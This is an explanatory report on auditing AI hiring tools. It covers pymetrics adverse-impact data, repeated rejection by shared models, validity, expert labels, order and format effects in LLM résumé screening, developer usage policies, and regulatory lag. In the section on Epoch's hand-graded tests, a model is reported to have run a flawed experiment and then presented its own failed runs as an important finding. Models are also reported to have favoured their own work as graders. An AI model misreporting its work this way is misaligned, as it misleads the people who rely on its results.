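Running the test on hundreds of jobs also produces many false alarms. A test that wrongly flags one fair job in 20 would flag about 39 of 772 fair jobs. To limit these errors, the researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter standard when there are many tests. It starts from each job's p-value, the probability that luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed.

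Suppose an analyst tests five jobs and gets p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.041 and 0.30. Without a correction, the first four count as significant because they are below 0.05. The correction compares the smallest with 0.01, the next with 0.02, and so on up to 0.05. The analyst finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, here 0.028 against 0.03, and flags that job and every job with a smaller p-value, so the job at 0.041 drops out. Across many such analyses, no more than about 5% of the flagged jobs should be false alarms.

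In the pymetrics data, the correction cut the share of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%. The lower figure is the better estimate of how common the problem was. Bommasani and colleagues think the uncorrected results may be equally relevant to enforcement, because the EEOC can choose to investigate particular employers whose positions show adverse impact.

Neither figure is a precise estimate. About 60% of applicants have no recorded race. The researchers expect this to make their totals too low, since they could not count affected applicants who had not stated their race and had to leave out positions with too little data. But people who state their race may score differently from those who don't, which could make the measured selection rates too high or too low. Many applicants also lived outside the United States, where the four-fifths rule does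 not apply.

The data also come from one vendor and end in 2022. Tools that use a general-purpose model to read résumés may produce different patterns.

### People rejected everywhere

Another kind of harm, being rejected everywhere, appears only when a researcher follows the same applicant across employers. Of the people who applied to four pymetrics positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If every position had rejected people at that rate and each decision had been independent, only about 3% would have been rejected for all four. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected for all ten. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using each position's own rejection rate, and found that more people were rejected everywhere than chance would predict, however many positions they had applied to.

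The way pymetrics worked partly explains this. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and the company reused an applicant's results for 330 days, so one bad session could count against someone for most of a year. 42 models also served more than one employer, so an applicant who failed with one company was certain to fail with another that used the same model.

The researchers also asked pymetrics to run a sample of applicants through its other models, and got usable results for 939 people and 495 models. Every applicant received a recommendation from at least 52 models. In a simulation where people applied more widely than they really had, though not everywhere, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

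The researchers compared this with an earlier experiment that had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the number of applicants whom every company rejected was close to what would be expected by chance. This suggests that the shared vendor caused the extra rejections at pymetrics clients, but the invented résumés were designed to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants vary in ability. A weak candidate may be rejected repeatedly even if every employer judges independently. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of applicants' quality, and they acknowledge that this affects the finding.

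Experts also disagree about whether a shared algorithm shuts more people out of work. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that if 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without a job whether or not the employers share an algorithm. If employers hire in turn, the runner-up at one can be the top remaining choice at the next. They also argue that passing a first screen is often of little value to someone who never gets the job. Their model assumes that employers rank everyone and fill a fixed number of posts, but pymetrics applied a cut-off. Its data also don't show who was eventually hired, so they establish that rejections clustered on certain people, but not that those people stayed unemployed longer.

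### Whether a score measures what the job requires

A hiring tool can pass the four-fifths rule for every job and still be bad at choosing employees. Work psychologists call a test valid if its score measures what the job requires. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to be warehouse supervisors, and 30 in each group would do the job well. One tool recommends 50 men and 50 women at random and finds about 15 good supervisors in each group. Another also recommends 50 men and 50 women but finds 27 of the 30 in each group. Both tools have an impact ratio of 1.00, but only the second helps the employer choose good supervisors.

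The Uniform Guidelines accept several kinds of evidence that a hiring test is valid. An employer can show that scores predict later performance, that the test is a sample of the work itself, or that it measures a trait the job demands. Each requires knowledge of the job. A forklift exercise might be good evidence when hiring a forklift driver but weak evidence when hiring someone who will mainly plan shifts.

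A psychologist would question how pymetrics trained its models. A model that separates current employees from random people learns what the employees have in common, which may have little to do with why they are good at their work. If a bank's analysts are mostly recent graduates with quick reactions, the model may reward quick reactions. Bommasani and colleagues did not measure validity, so the models might still have selected good employees. TU Delft's *Assumptions of AI hiring and their impact on job seekers* (2024) describes research that raises similar concerns about assessment games and automated interviews in general.

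A valid test must also be reasonably consistent. At a multinational that used assessment games from another vendor, one rejected candidate opened a second account and got high scores. He might have improved with practice, or the games might have measured something that changes from day to day. Either would be a concern if the score is meant to reflect a lasting trait.

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested language models for both bias and the ability to recognise qualifications. They wrote 210 résumés for 14 jobs in fields such as law, medicine and education, and varied the qualifications in a known way. Fifteen domain experts checked that the hiring criteria made sense and that the stronger résumés were in fact stronger. Four language models then judged the résumés in six formats. The researchers found little or no bias linked to names that suggested an applicant's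 race, ethnicity or caste.

The models' ability to tell candidates apart depended on how the researchers asked. Numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail ratings did. When a model compared two résumés, their order affected its choice. An audit that only swapped names would have missed these faults. An employer could also make a model worse at telling candidates apart by switching from scores to pass or fail, without changing the model or the résumés.

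### Labels made by experts

Developers often ask experts to label examples, then use those labels, which they call "ground truth", to train and test a model. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* gives the example of a hiring tool, for which past candidates are labeled "good candidate" or "not a good candidate".

An expert's label can leave out most of what the expert knows. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent 11 months in the radiology department of a large US hospital, where managers who were also radiologists were deciding whether to adopt five AI tools. All five had scored well against labels from qualified experts, but none met expectations when the managers tried them.

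One of the tools estimated the age of a child's bones from an X-ray of the hand. Radiologists do this by comparing the image with a medical atlas, but they use different atlases and methods, and the same radiologist may give a different answer on another day. No test can establish the child's "true" bone age, so a tool that agreed with every label would only have matched one set of uncertain opinions.

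Another tool looked for cancer in a single mammogram. A radiologist would combine the image with other medical information, and might order another scan or a biopsy before reaching a diagnosis. Lebovitz and colleagues call the recorded answer "know-what" and the practical skill behind it "know-how". The labels contained only the know-what, so the managers could not tell from a high accuracy score whether a tool could do the radiologists' work.

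The study covered one department and tools from 2019, so it is poor evidence about how well AI reads scans today. The problem with labels does not depend on the technology, though, and is likely to be worse in hiring. A later biopsy can often confirm or correct a radiologist's judgement about a tumour, but an employer has no such check on the applicants it rejects. A recruiter may also mark someone "not a good candidate" because the job was already filled or the salary was too low. A developer who sees only the label would train the model to treat that applicant's qualifications as weak.

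### Expert grading outside hiring

General tests of AI models have a similar weakness. Benchmarks are standard sets of tasks used to score and compare models, and their designers often choose tasks that are easy to grade. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into an index. It also tests models on some of its own regular work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and its staff grade the results by hand.

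In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) score a model by the share of requirements it meets from a list that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Only a score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In one test, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A reader who did not know how to design such an experiment might have believed it.

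In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including newer versions. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on the benchmark index, but under hand grading GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six met the employee standard on any task. The models also tended to prefer their own work to better work by people, which is a reason not to use them as graders.

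Epoch tested the models on its own work and set the standard itself, so another organisation might rank them differently. That is a reason for anyone choosing a model to have people who know the job grade it on the actual work. A hiring vendor that relied on the index would have thought the two models about equally good, and it could not have learned from either the index or Epoch's tasks which was better at judging warehouse supervisors.

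### Building a hiring system without experts

The developers of one hiring system for a large international organisation first aimed to keep experts out. Machine learning can seem to make this possible, because a model can look for patterns in the data about who succeeds. But the system had to be useful to the people doing the hiring, and over two years the developers alternately excluded expert knowledge and brought it back. They ended up with a method that relied on both machine learning and expert knowledge. Working on the system also led both groups to think about how each of them reached conclusions.

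van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman (2019), in *Hiring Algorithms*, describe what happened when a European multinational, which they call MultiCo, put such a system into use. It received more than 10,000 applications a year for 100 trainee places, and bought games and automated video interviews from an outside vendor. The researchers spent 726 hours watching recruiters, managers and the company's data team at work between October 2018 and April 2019.

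In a pilot, about 350 trainee candidates and 40 top-performing employees completed the games and interviews. The human resources team already worried about bias in its selection process and took the results as confirmation. Assessors tended to choose extraverted candidates, yet the top performers were less extraverted than the average employee. Without the pilot, the assessors might never have noticed this preference.

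The data team had something to learn too. It had calculated a single cut-off score, which the HR team wanted to apply to everyone for fairness. Recruiters soon found that it did not work across the company. A management programme in Germany had enough good applicants to require a score of at least 85%, but a supply-chain programme in the UK had too few to be so selective. Recruiters began to make exceptions, and the HR manager went back to the data team for cut-offs that took local conditions into account. The recruiters already knew about these differences, which the pilot data did not show.

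Even an accurate system can fail if it does not fit the way recruiters work. In one such case, which VU Amsterdam uses to teach developers, a complex program for matching candidates to jobs failed, while a simpler tool that pointed out candidates the recruiters had overlooked succeeded.

### Where domain experts go wrong

The assessors' preference for extraverts is also a reason to be cautious about expert judgement. They had years of experience and company training in avoiding bias, yet they still seem to have favoured a trait that the company's best employees tended to lack. The evidence is not conclusive, since the pilot included only 40 top performers and MultiCo identified them from appraisal scores, which may themselves be biased. But Roy and colleagues also cite a study that linked managers' exceptions to a hiring test's recommendations with shorter stays in the job. A regulator that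 asks experienced recruiters what a good candidate looks like may get a description of the people they already hire.

Experts also disagree about what fairness requires. At MultiCo, everyone had seemed to agree before the system arrived, when fairness mostly meant avoiding personal bias. van den Broek and colleagues found that the agreement broke down once people had to use it:

- The HR manager wanted the same rules for every candidate throughout the recruitment season.
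- Some recruiters wanted to give a chance to people just below the cut-off.
- Some candidates felt that playing games gave them no opportunity to show what they could do.
- A sales manager wanted to hire his intern, who had done well at work but scored 30% on the games.

Each had a reasonable case. A fixed cut-off protects candidates from favouritism, but it ignores good evidence such as a successful internship. MultiCo could not have learned from more data which of these mattered most. If a regulator consults only one such group, it may mistake that group's priorities for a settled professional standard.

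In spring 2019, the manager of the data team presented results showing that human assessors had rejected candidates with match scores of 92%. The HR manager asked whether the AI assessment worked, while the data manager asked the same about the human assessment. Nobody could tell from those results which assessment was right, because MultiCo had not hired the candidates.

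## How unforeseen uses escape assessment

MultiCo's recruiters and data team disagreed about whether their system worked, but they all knew it was a hiring system, and the company had piloted it first. A recruiter who pastes 30 résumés into a chatbot and types "rank these for a warehouse supervisor job" is using a general-purpose model as a screening tool without a pilot, and probably nobody has tested it for that use.

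### Tools with one purpose and tools with many

Before a company can train a single-purpose tool, it has to decide what the tool should do and what counts as a right answer. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) uses examples from policing to explain why this helps assessors. The developer of a face-matching system trains it on photographs with known answers. Testing it on similar photographs then gives an error rate, which an assessor can compare across ethnic groups. Because every face-matching system does the same job, a weakness that researchers find in one may also exist in the others. Single-purpose tools also need good data and specialist engineers, so regulators have fewer tools to track.

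pymetrics, whose models could do nothing but score gameplay, built tools of this kind. Having a single purpose made their adverse impact measurable but did not prevent it.

A developer trains a general-purpose model on billions of documents without preparing it for any particular job. Adding another use takes only a written instruction. Hadfield and Clark (2026) conclude in *Regulatory Markets* that the engineers cannot anticipate and test every use, while people who invent new uses may know too little about the model's design to foresee how it could fail. Clark works for Anthropic, so this conclusion partly reflects a developer's view of developers' limits.

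OpenAI and Anthropic both name employment in their usage policies, so hiring is a foreseen use, and either company could test a new model on résumés before releasing it. But neither can foresee the particular combination of job, instruction and cut-off that an employer will use, and that combination can decide who gets an interview.

### From developer to recruiter

The logistics company's tool shows how much can change after a developer finishes testing. The developer measures the model's general abilities and looks for dangerous behaviour, then sells access to the vendor.

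The vendor adds its page of instructions and decides how much of each résumé to send. The developer receives these instructions with every request but has little reason to read them. The employer sees the scores and the vendor's brochure.

The logistics company supplies the job advertisement and the cut-off. The vendor may be able to look up both in the customer's settings. The developer never sees the cut-off, because the vendor's software applies it after the model has produced its output.

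The recruiter can then change the tool again without telling anyone. Suppose the software has a box for extra instructions, and the recruiter types "prefer people who live nearby". In a segregated city, that could shut out most applicants of one race. The vendor's records would contain the instruction, but the recruiter's manager might never ask for them. If the recruiter used a personal chatbot account instead, only the recruiter and the chatbot's developer would have a record of the instruction.

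### Usage logs and published studies

Developers have the broadest evidence of how people use their models. Outside experts see only the studies that developers choose to publish, which contain little about hiring.

*Work at the Frontier*, a large OpenAI study published in July 2026, suggests that people often use ChatGPT for work outside their own field. Researchers took a random sample of work-related messages from US users whose occupations they knew and matched each message to a task in O*NET, a US catalogue of occupations. After they excluded generic work such as writing emails, 43.5% of the remaining messages concerned a task from an occupation other than the user's. A warehouse manager who asks ChatGPT to sort job applicants would fit this pattern, but the figure does not show how many people use it that way.

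The method also limits what outsiders can learn. According to TechInformed's *OpenAI finds users venturing beyond their job roles with ChatGPT*, the study covered more than 800,000 messages, and ChatGPT assigned each one to a single main activity. An employment lawyer might want to know whether the user asked for a summary of the applicants or a ranking, and whether anyone read the résumés as well, but a single label doesn't show this. OpenAI also publishes regular estimates called Signals, which cover the kinds of work people bring to ChatGPT and leave out detail where it might compromise privacy.

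Anthropic has published one figure that includes recruitment. In September 2025, it reported that 1.9% of a sample of requests from business customers involved processing "business & recruitment data". The category combines two kinds of work, so the share that concerned job applicants could be anything up to 1.9%. The figure is also more than a year old. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations by what the model produced, such as an explanation, a document or an email. The main text mentions that job seekers work on their applications less at weekends, but it gives no figure for employers screening applicants. A ranked shortlist of applicants would probably count as a document or an analysis, along with sales reports and meeting notes.

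Some uses are too rare or too indirect to appear in a developer's usage data. In its 2025 analysis of chat conversations, Anthropic left out any group of similar requests with fewer than 500 conversations or 250 accounts. This protects users' privacy, but a screening method shared by 200 recruiters would not appear as its own category. The business figures cover only customers who connect to Anthropic directly, so they miss a hiring vendor that uses Claude through a cloud provider.

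Anthropic has publicly released the aggregated data behind its 2025 report. Outsiders can recombine the categories, but they cannot re-sort the original conversations to answer their own questions. A developer could do that for them, for example by counting how many business accounts send it résumés and ask for a score. Even then, the logs would contain the résumé, the instruction and the answer, but usually not whether the applicant got an interview.

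### What usage policies require

Developers do set rules for employers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists employment as a high-risk area, including screening, ranking, advancing or rejecting candidates. The current version, which took effect on 12 November 2026 according to the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, sets two conditions. Before the employer acts on the model's recommendation, someone with the training or experience to evaluate it must review it and have the authority to change it. The candidate must also receive a clear statement that AI played a part.

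OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit customers from automating high-stakes actions in employment without human review. They also prohibit evaluating people based on their "personal traits". That might rule out tools that score an applicant's personality, though OpenAI does not define the term.

An older version of Anthropic's policy banned automated decisions about whether someone was employable. In 2025, Anthropic said its high-risk safeguards applied when a model's output went to consumers, not when one business dealt with another. A vendor that sent scores to an employer could have read this as an exemption. The current requirements apply to anyone who uses the model to make a recommendation about whether someone is employable.

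Some recruiting uses probably still fall outside the rules. Anthropic exempts internal summaries that are not the final recommendation. A recruiter might ask for three lines on each of 200 applicants and read nothing else. If the model leaves out someone's forklift certificate, that person may miss out on the job even though a human made the decision. Relins and Birks describe the same problem in policing, where a summary of an incident report seems like routine paperwork until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether to escalate a safeguarding concern.

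Both companies monitor compliance and can cut off customers who break the rules, but neither policy gives outsiders a way to verify that employers comply. Human review takes place at the employer, so even the developer cannot confirm it. A recruiter who approves 90 recommendations in two minutes and one who reads every résumé could leave identical records in the developer's logs. An applicant could complain that nobody told her about the AI, but she would first have to find out that the employer used it. Even if she gets a notice, it does not have to name Anthropic or Claude, so she may not know whose policy applies.

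OpenAI used to know more about the products built on its models. Its changelog shows that developers needed its approval for their applications until October 2022 and had to register them until November of that year. OpenAI then switched to a mix of automated and manual monitoring. A regulator could have asked OpenAI which hiring tools were on the register, though the register would not have shown how recruiters used each one.

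### When every part passes and the whole fails

Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that a hiring tool can discriminate even if each of its parts appears unbiased when tested alone. In their example, a parser turns a résumé into a table of facts, a model ranks applicants using that table, and the employer sets a cut-off. When a tool combines parts from several suppliers, each supplier may therefore honestly report that its own part is fair, even if the whole tool discriminates.

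Suppose the logistics company buys a system like this and receives applications from another 100 men and 100 women. The parser leaves the "years of experience" field blank whenever a résumé shows a long gap between jobs. It produces complete records for 90 of the men and 75 of the women. The ranking model's vendor tests the model on complete records for all 200 applicants and finds that men and women have the same average score. The logistics company tests its cut-off on the same records, and 60 men and 60 women pass.

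When the company connects the parts, the ranking model treats a blank as no experience, so nobody with a blank passes. People with long careers have had more time to take a break, so most of the blanks belong to strong applicants. Of those with blanks, 8 of the 10 men and 20 of the 25 women would otherwise have passed. Without them, 52 men and 40 women pass.

| What the test covers | Men | Women | Women's result ÷ men's |
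|---|---|---|---|
| Parser alone: complete records | 90 of 100 | 75 of 100 | 0.83 |
| Ranking model alone: average score | 68 | 68 | 1.00 |
| Cut-off alone: applicants who pass | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Whole system: applicants who pass | 52 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.77 |

Each part meets the 0.8 threshold, but the whole system does not. Any of the three companies could fix this, but each can plausibly blame the other two. The parser's supplier could calculate the missing figure from the dates, the ranking vendor could treat a blank as unknown, or the employer could have someone read the incomplete résumés.

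Suppliers may also pursue different kinds of fairness. One might hide applicants' sex from its software, another equalise selection rates, and a third equalise error rates. Common definitions of fairness can conflict, so Sharma and Molamohammadi warn that a system built from such parts may satisfy none of them. They ran no experiment, so they can show that this is possible but not how often it happens.

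They also make the stronger claim that even if all the parties cooperated, no single one could see enough to audit the whole system. They are probably right about most employers and vendors if they mean that nobody can do it from their present position, but full cooperation would change those positions. The logistics company could find the 0.77 in its own records without understanding any of the parts. With the suppliers' help, an auditor could fill in the blanks by hand and run the ranking model again. The gap would disappear, which would show that the problem arose where the parser's output met the ranking model. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend that auditors test components both separately and together to find where bias emerges, which makes sense only if an auditor can see enough to do it.

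Their claim is more convincing for past decisions, because vendors may not keep old versions of their models and employers may not record the settings they used. If the ranking model used to reject someone last spring no longer exists, nobody can rerun the decision.

### How the wording of a request changes the result

Even with one model and one supplier, the result can depend on the kind of answer the tool requires, as Roy and colleagues found with their 210 résumés. For each job, they started with a résumé that had only the required qualifications, then removed up to three of those or added up to three preferred ones, in every combination, which gave 15 versions per job. The four models, whose weights are public, judged each résumé 20 times.

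The researchers asked the model to judge applicants in six ways: shortlisting or rejecting an applicant, rating them from 1 to 5, scoring them from 0 to 100, filling in a checklist of qualifications, choosing between two résumés, and ranking four.

One model, MiniMax-M3, scored the basic résumé for a software engineer 72 on average. The average fell to 59.5 when three of the required qualifications were removed, and rose to 81.2 when three preferred qualifications were added to the basic version. But when the researchers asked only whether to shortlist the applicant, the model's answer was yes for every version every time. An employer who asked only for a yes or no would have missed the clear difference between these applicants that the scores showed.

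The checklist had a different weakness. All four models reliably detected when a preferred qualification was present, but they varied widely in detecting when a required one was missing. MiniMax-M3 identified 26% of these omissions and DeepSeek-V4-Pro identified 87%.

When models compared résumés, the order could matter more than the quality. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra chose the stronger of two résumés less than half the time when it came first. In a group of four, the strongest was most likely to be chosen when it came last. A recruiter who pastes in applications in the order they arrived could therefore unknowingly put early applicants at a disadvantage.

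A cut-off that suits one model may not suit another. For each model, Roy and colleagues found the score that best separated the résumés it would shortlist from those it would reject. It was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra, and 73 for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. The logistics company's rejected applicant scored 61. The first two models would usually shortlist a résumé with that score, and the other two would usually reject it. If the vendor changed models and the employer kept its cut-off, the shortlist could change a great deal.

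Although caste-associated surnames made no significant difference on average, some individual scores differed widely. GPT-OSS-120B gave one weakened résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under the name Pooja Duraisamy. The researchers picked out such cases afterwards, and some differed in the opposite direction, so they are weak evidence of caste bias. Some of the gap may be chance variation of the kind Privacy International found. Whatever the cause, an applicant would have good reason to object to losing 23 points when only the name changed.

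The exact figures may not apply to other tools, because an AI model wrote the résumés, the jobs came from the Indian labour market, and the study did not include the leading commercial models. The experts' average agreement with the intended order of the résumés was 81%, so the answer key was also open to some dispute. The differences between ways of asking are still large enough to support the main conclusion that an employer should test the model and the decision rule together, for the job in question. A vendor that reports only the underlying model's score on a general test leaves out the instruction, the type of answer and the cut-off.

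### Whether experts have a method to use

Official guidance often tells public bodies to have qualified experts evaluate an AI system before using it. Relins and Birks object that, for general-purpose AI, this means relying on "expertise that does not yet exist". An expert needs criteria for a good result, a way to measure it and earlier findings to compare it with, and Relins and Birks think all three are missing.

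A model's summary of a witness statement could mislead a detective by omitting an important detail, even if every sentence in it is true. No answer key can list all the acceptable summaries. If the model does well on witness statements, an assessor still learns little about how it will handle reports of a child at risk.

Relins and Birks are just as doubtful about human review, the safeguard in both developers' policies. An officer can weigh a face match against other evidence without repeating the software's work, but checking a long summary requires reading the original documents, so the tool saves no time. The recruiter with 200 three-line summaries has the same problem.

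They also reject the idea that a vendor can solve the problem by selling a specialised product. They would treat any system as general-purpose if a general-purpose model performs even one of its steps, so the logistics company's tool would count. They want police forces to prefer single-purpose tools where practical, and to pause operational use of general-purpose models until researchers have developed methods and evidence for specific police tasks. They call this standard achievable, so they leave open the possibility that such models can be assessed.

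For résumé screening, some of those methods already exist. An employer can fix the model, the instruction, the type of answer and the cut-off, and test that combination before using it. A score is easier to check than a summary because it should not rise when an applicant loses a required qualification. Roy and colleagues tested for this, and Castleman and colleagues had earlier run a similar test. Once the tool is in use, the employer can track selection rates for each job and ask someone who knows the work to read a sample of the rejected résumés. Relins and Birks's claim that no criteria or methods exist, which they made about public services, is too sweeping for a tool that outputs a score.

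But the same results support another part of their argument. The models' faults persisted even in a narrow task, and findings about one model and one type of answer often did not hold for others. An employer therefore cannot rely on another company's good result and has to pay for its own test, which will cover only the faults that someone thought to look for.

Monitoring also helps only if the employer is prepared to act on what it finds. Relins and Birks warn that organisations struggle to give up a tool once staff depend on it and managers have promised savings. An employer can lower that risk by deciding in advance what result would lead it to stop using the tool. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend setting such limits and having a manual screening process to fall back on.

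None of this covers the recruiter who pastes résumés into a chatbot. The recruiter has no fixed instruction to test, and the employer has no records from which to calculate a selection rate. The case for a pause is much stronger here. An employer could ban the practice until it has chosen an instruction, tested it and arranged to keep the results, but it would still have to find out whether its recruiters were complying.

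## How rapid change outdates expert findings

An employer that tests its model, instruction and cut-off together learns only about that combination. If the vendor then moves to a newer model, the results are for a tool the employer no longer uses. Regulators face the same problem over a longer period, because a finding must pass through several stages before it can influence a rule.

### From a model's release to an enforced rule

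Researchers first need access to the model and to suitable job applications. They then run the study and publish it. Lawmakers who notice it have to draft and pass a bill, and an agency usually writes detailed rules before enforcing the law.

Research can be quick when output-only access is enough. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) tested eight language models on applications for teaching jobs, obtained from a Texas school district through a public records request. Their paper came out in April 2024, about a month after the newest of the eight models. Records of real hiring decisions take longer to reach the public. The pymetrics data end in December 2022, and the analysis that found adverse impact in individual jobs appeared in 2026.

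| Stage | Example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Release to published study | ChatGPT (November 2022) to the Texas study (April 2024) | 17 months |
| Last hiring record to published study | pymetrics (December 2022 to 2026) | More than 3 years |
| Bill to vote | New York City's hiring audit law (February 2020 to November 2021) | 20 months |
| Vote to enforcement | The same law (November 2021 to July 2023) | 20 months |
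| Proposal to parliamentary vote | The EU's AI Act (April 2021 to March 2024) | 35 months |

New York's council voted a year before ChatGPT's release, and the city began enforcement seven months after it. If another city had started drafting a law on the day the Texas study appeared and had moved at New York's pace, enforcement would begin around August 2027, nearly five years after ChatGPT's release. Some of that time is useful, since employers need notice and the public needs a chance to comment, but a two-year delay between a finding and an enforced rule would be fast by these standards.

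### How quickly models improve at software tasks

The best-known measure of the pace of AI progress comes from METR, the evaluator that examined Anthropic's research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported in November that the length of the tasks leading models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs, doubles about every 3.6 months. The tasks mostly involve software.

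METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. Each AI model then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

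Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person takes to do the task, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. If h is four hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a one-hour task and a 20% chance on a 16-hour task. The model usually works several times faster than a person, so a four-hour horizon does not mean it runs for four hours.

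A doubling every 3.6 months adds up quickly over a two-year delay:

24 months ÷ 3.6 months ≈ 6.7 doublings

2^6.7 ≈ 100

By the time a rule took effect, the leading models could complete tasks about a hundred times as long as those lawmakers had read about.

The estimate of the pace has also gone out of date. In March 2025, METR put the doubling time at about seven months, which would mean elevenfold growth over two years. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* used a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, which would mean nearly 50-fold growth over two years.

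Forecasters have struggled to keep up as well. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative because a new model had already reached about 12 hours. Kinniment and colleagues have since measured time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. That is close to the original guess, but the two figures are only loosely comparable because the tasks changed.

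The trend is more certain than the figure for any one model. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error could change individual horizons by a factor of 2.3. If the 3.6-month doubling time were wrong by 10% in either direction, growth over two years would be between 67-fold and 170-fold.

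A hundredfold increase in the length of tasks that AI models can complete also doesn't mean a hundredfold increase in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 METR tasks and found that difficulty for models barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

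### Why the figure does not apply to hiring judgements

A recruiter can read a résumé in a few minutes, so screening is hard for reasons other than the length of the task. A model that can now finish a day's programming may therefore be no better than earlier models at judging which of two warehouse supervisors would treat staff well.

Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for correct answers. This works best when software can check the answers, as it can in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI found faster progress in those areas and cautioned that the speedup may not extend to tasks where correctness is harder to verify. Hiring is such a task, since employers never learn how the people they rejected would have performed.

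Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two METR tests that required judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newer models came closer to designing useful evaluations than those of a year earlier, but METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

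Even among tasks with clear answers, time horizons vary widely. One of the main researchers behind the measure, writing for METR (2026), reported that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software work. A 50% success rate is also too low for many uses. For example, an employer would not consider a hiring tool reliable if it wrongly rejected half the good applicants.

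Results inside AI companies may also lag behind the benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style estimates of task length with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own research work. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task length was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

Fairness cannot be measured as a length, and it does not necessarily improve as models do. Gaebler and colleagues point out that the final stage of training, which developers use to make a model's answers more acceptable, can leave traces of bias that are hard to predict. A new model might therefore favour a group that the old one marked down. A regulator has good reason to expect different models in two years, based on the doubling time, but cannot use it to work out whether they will be fairer.

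### Name bias in successive models

The only way to find out whether a finding still holds for newer models is to test again. Researchers have repeatedly examined whether language models score a résumé differently when the applicant's name changes, and their results have varied.

In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested retrieval systems, which turn résumés and job descriptions into lists of numbers and rank the résumés by how closely they match the descriptions. The systems more often favoured names associated with White people and with men.

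The Texas study found nearly the reverse that same year. Gaebler and colleagues took the applications of 801 real candidates and made eight versions of each, changing names, pronouns and other clues to cover every combination of four racial groups and two sexes. They then asked the models for a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5. The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than White ones.

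| Study | Systems tested | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan (2024) | Retrieval systems | Changed names | More often favoured White and male names |
| Gaebler and colleagues (2024) | Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral | Changed names, pronouns and other clues in real applications | Moderately higher scores for women and, generally, for minority candidates |
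| An and colleagues (2025) | Several language models | Changed names at comparable qualifications | Higher scores for women, lower scores for Black men |
| Castleman and colleagues (2026) | Nine models from 2025 or earlier | Compared equally qualified pairs with different signs of race and gender | Some models favoured Black and women candidates in some occupations |
| Roy and colleagues (2026) | Four models with public weights | Changed names on AI-written résumés for Indian jobs | Little or no bias on average |

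The tests changed along with the models, so the last row doesn't establish that newer models have overcome the problem. The studies had models rank résumés by similarity, score them or choose from a pair, and they used different jobs, countries, names and kinds of résumé. Roy and colleagues cite a 2026 audit by Vohra and Ravikiran in which ties and a preference for one position in the list mattered about as much as the demographic effects being measured. Two studies could therefore get different results on bias because they handled the order of the résumés differently.

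An average near zero can also hide differences that cancel out, like the large gaps in both directions that Roy and colleagues found between individual names. Such an average suggests there is no consistent bias against a group, but it doesn't show that names have no effect.

The Texas study most clearly separates the effects of the model from those of the test design. All eight models received the same applications, so the smaller racial differences shown by Mistral's model must reflect the model rather than the test. The researchers then varied the test for GPT-3.5 alone, rewording the instructions, leaving out the interviews, and replacing the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. The pattern persisted each time.

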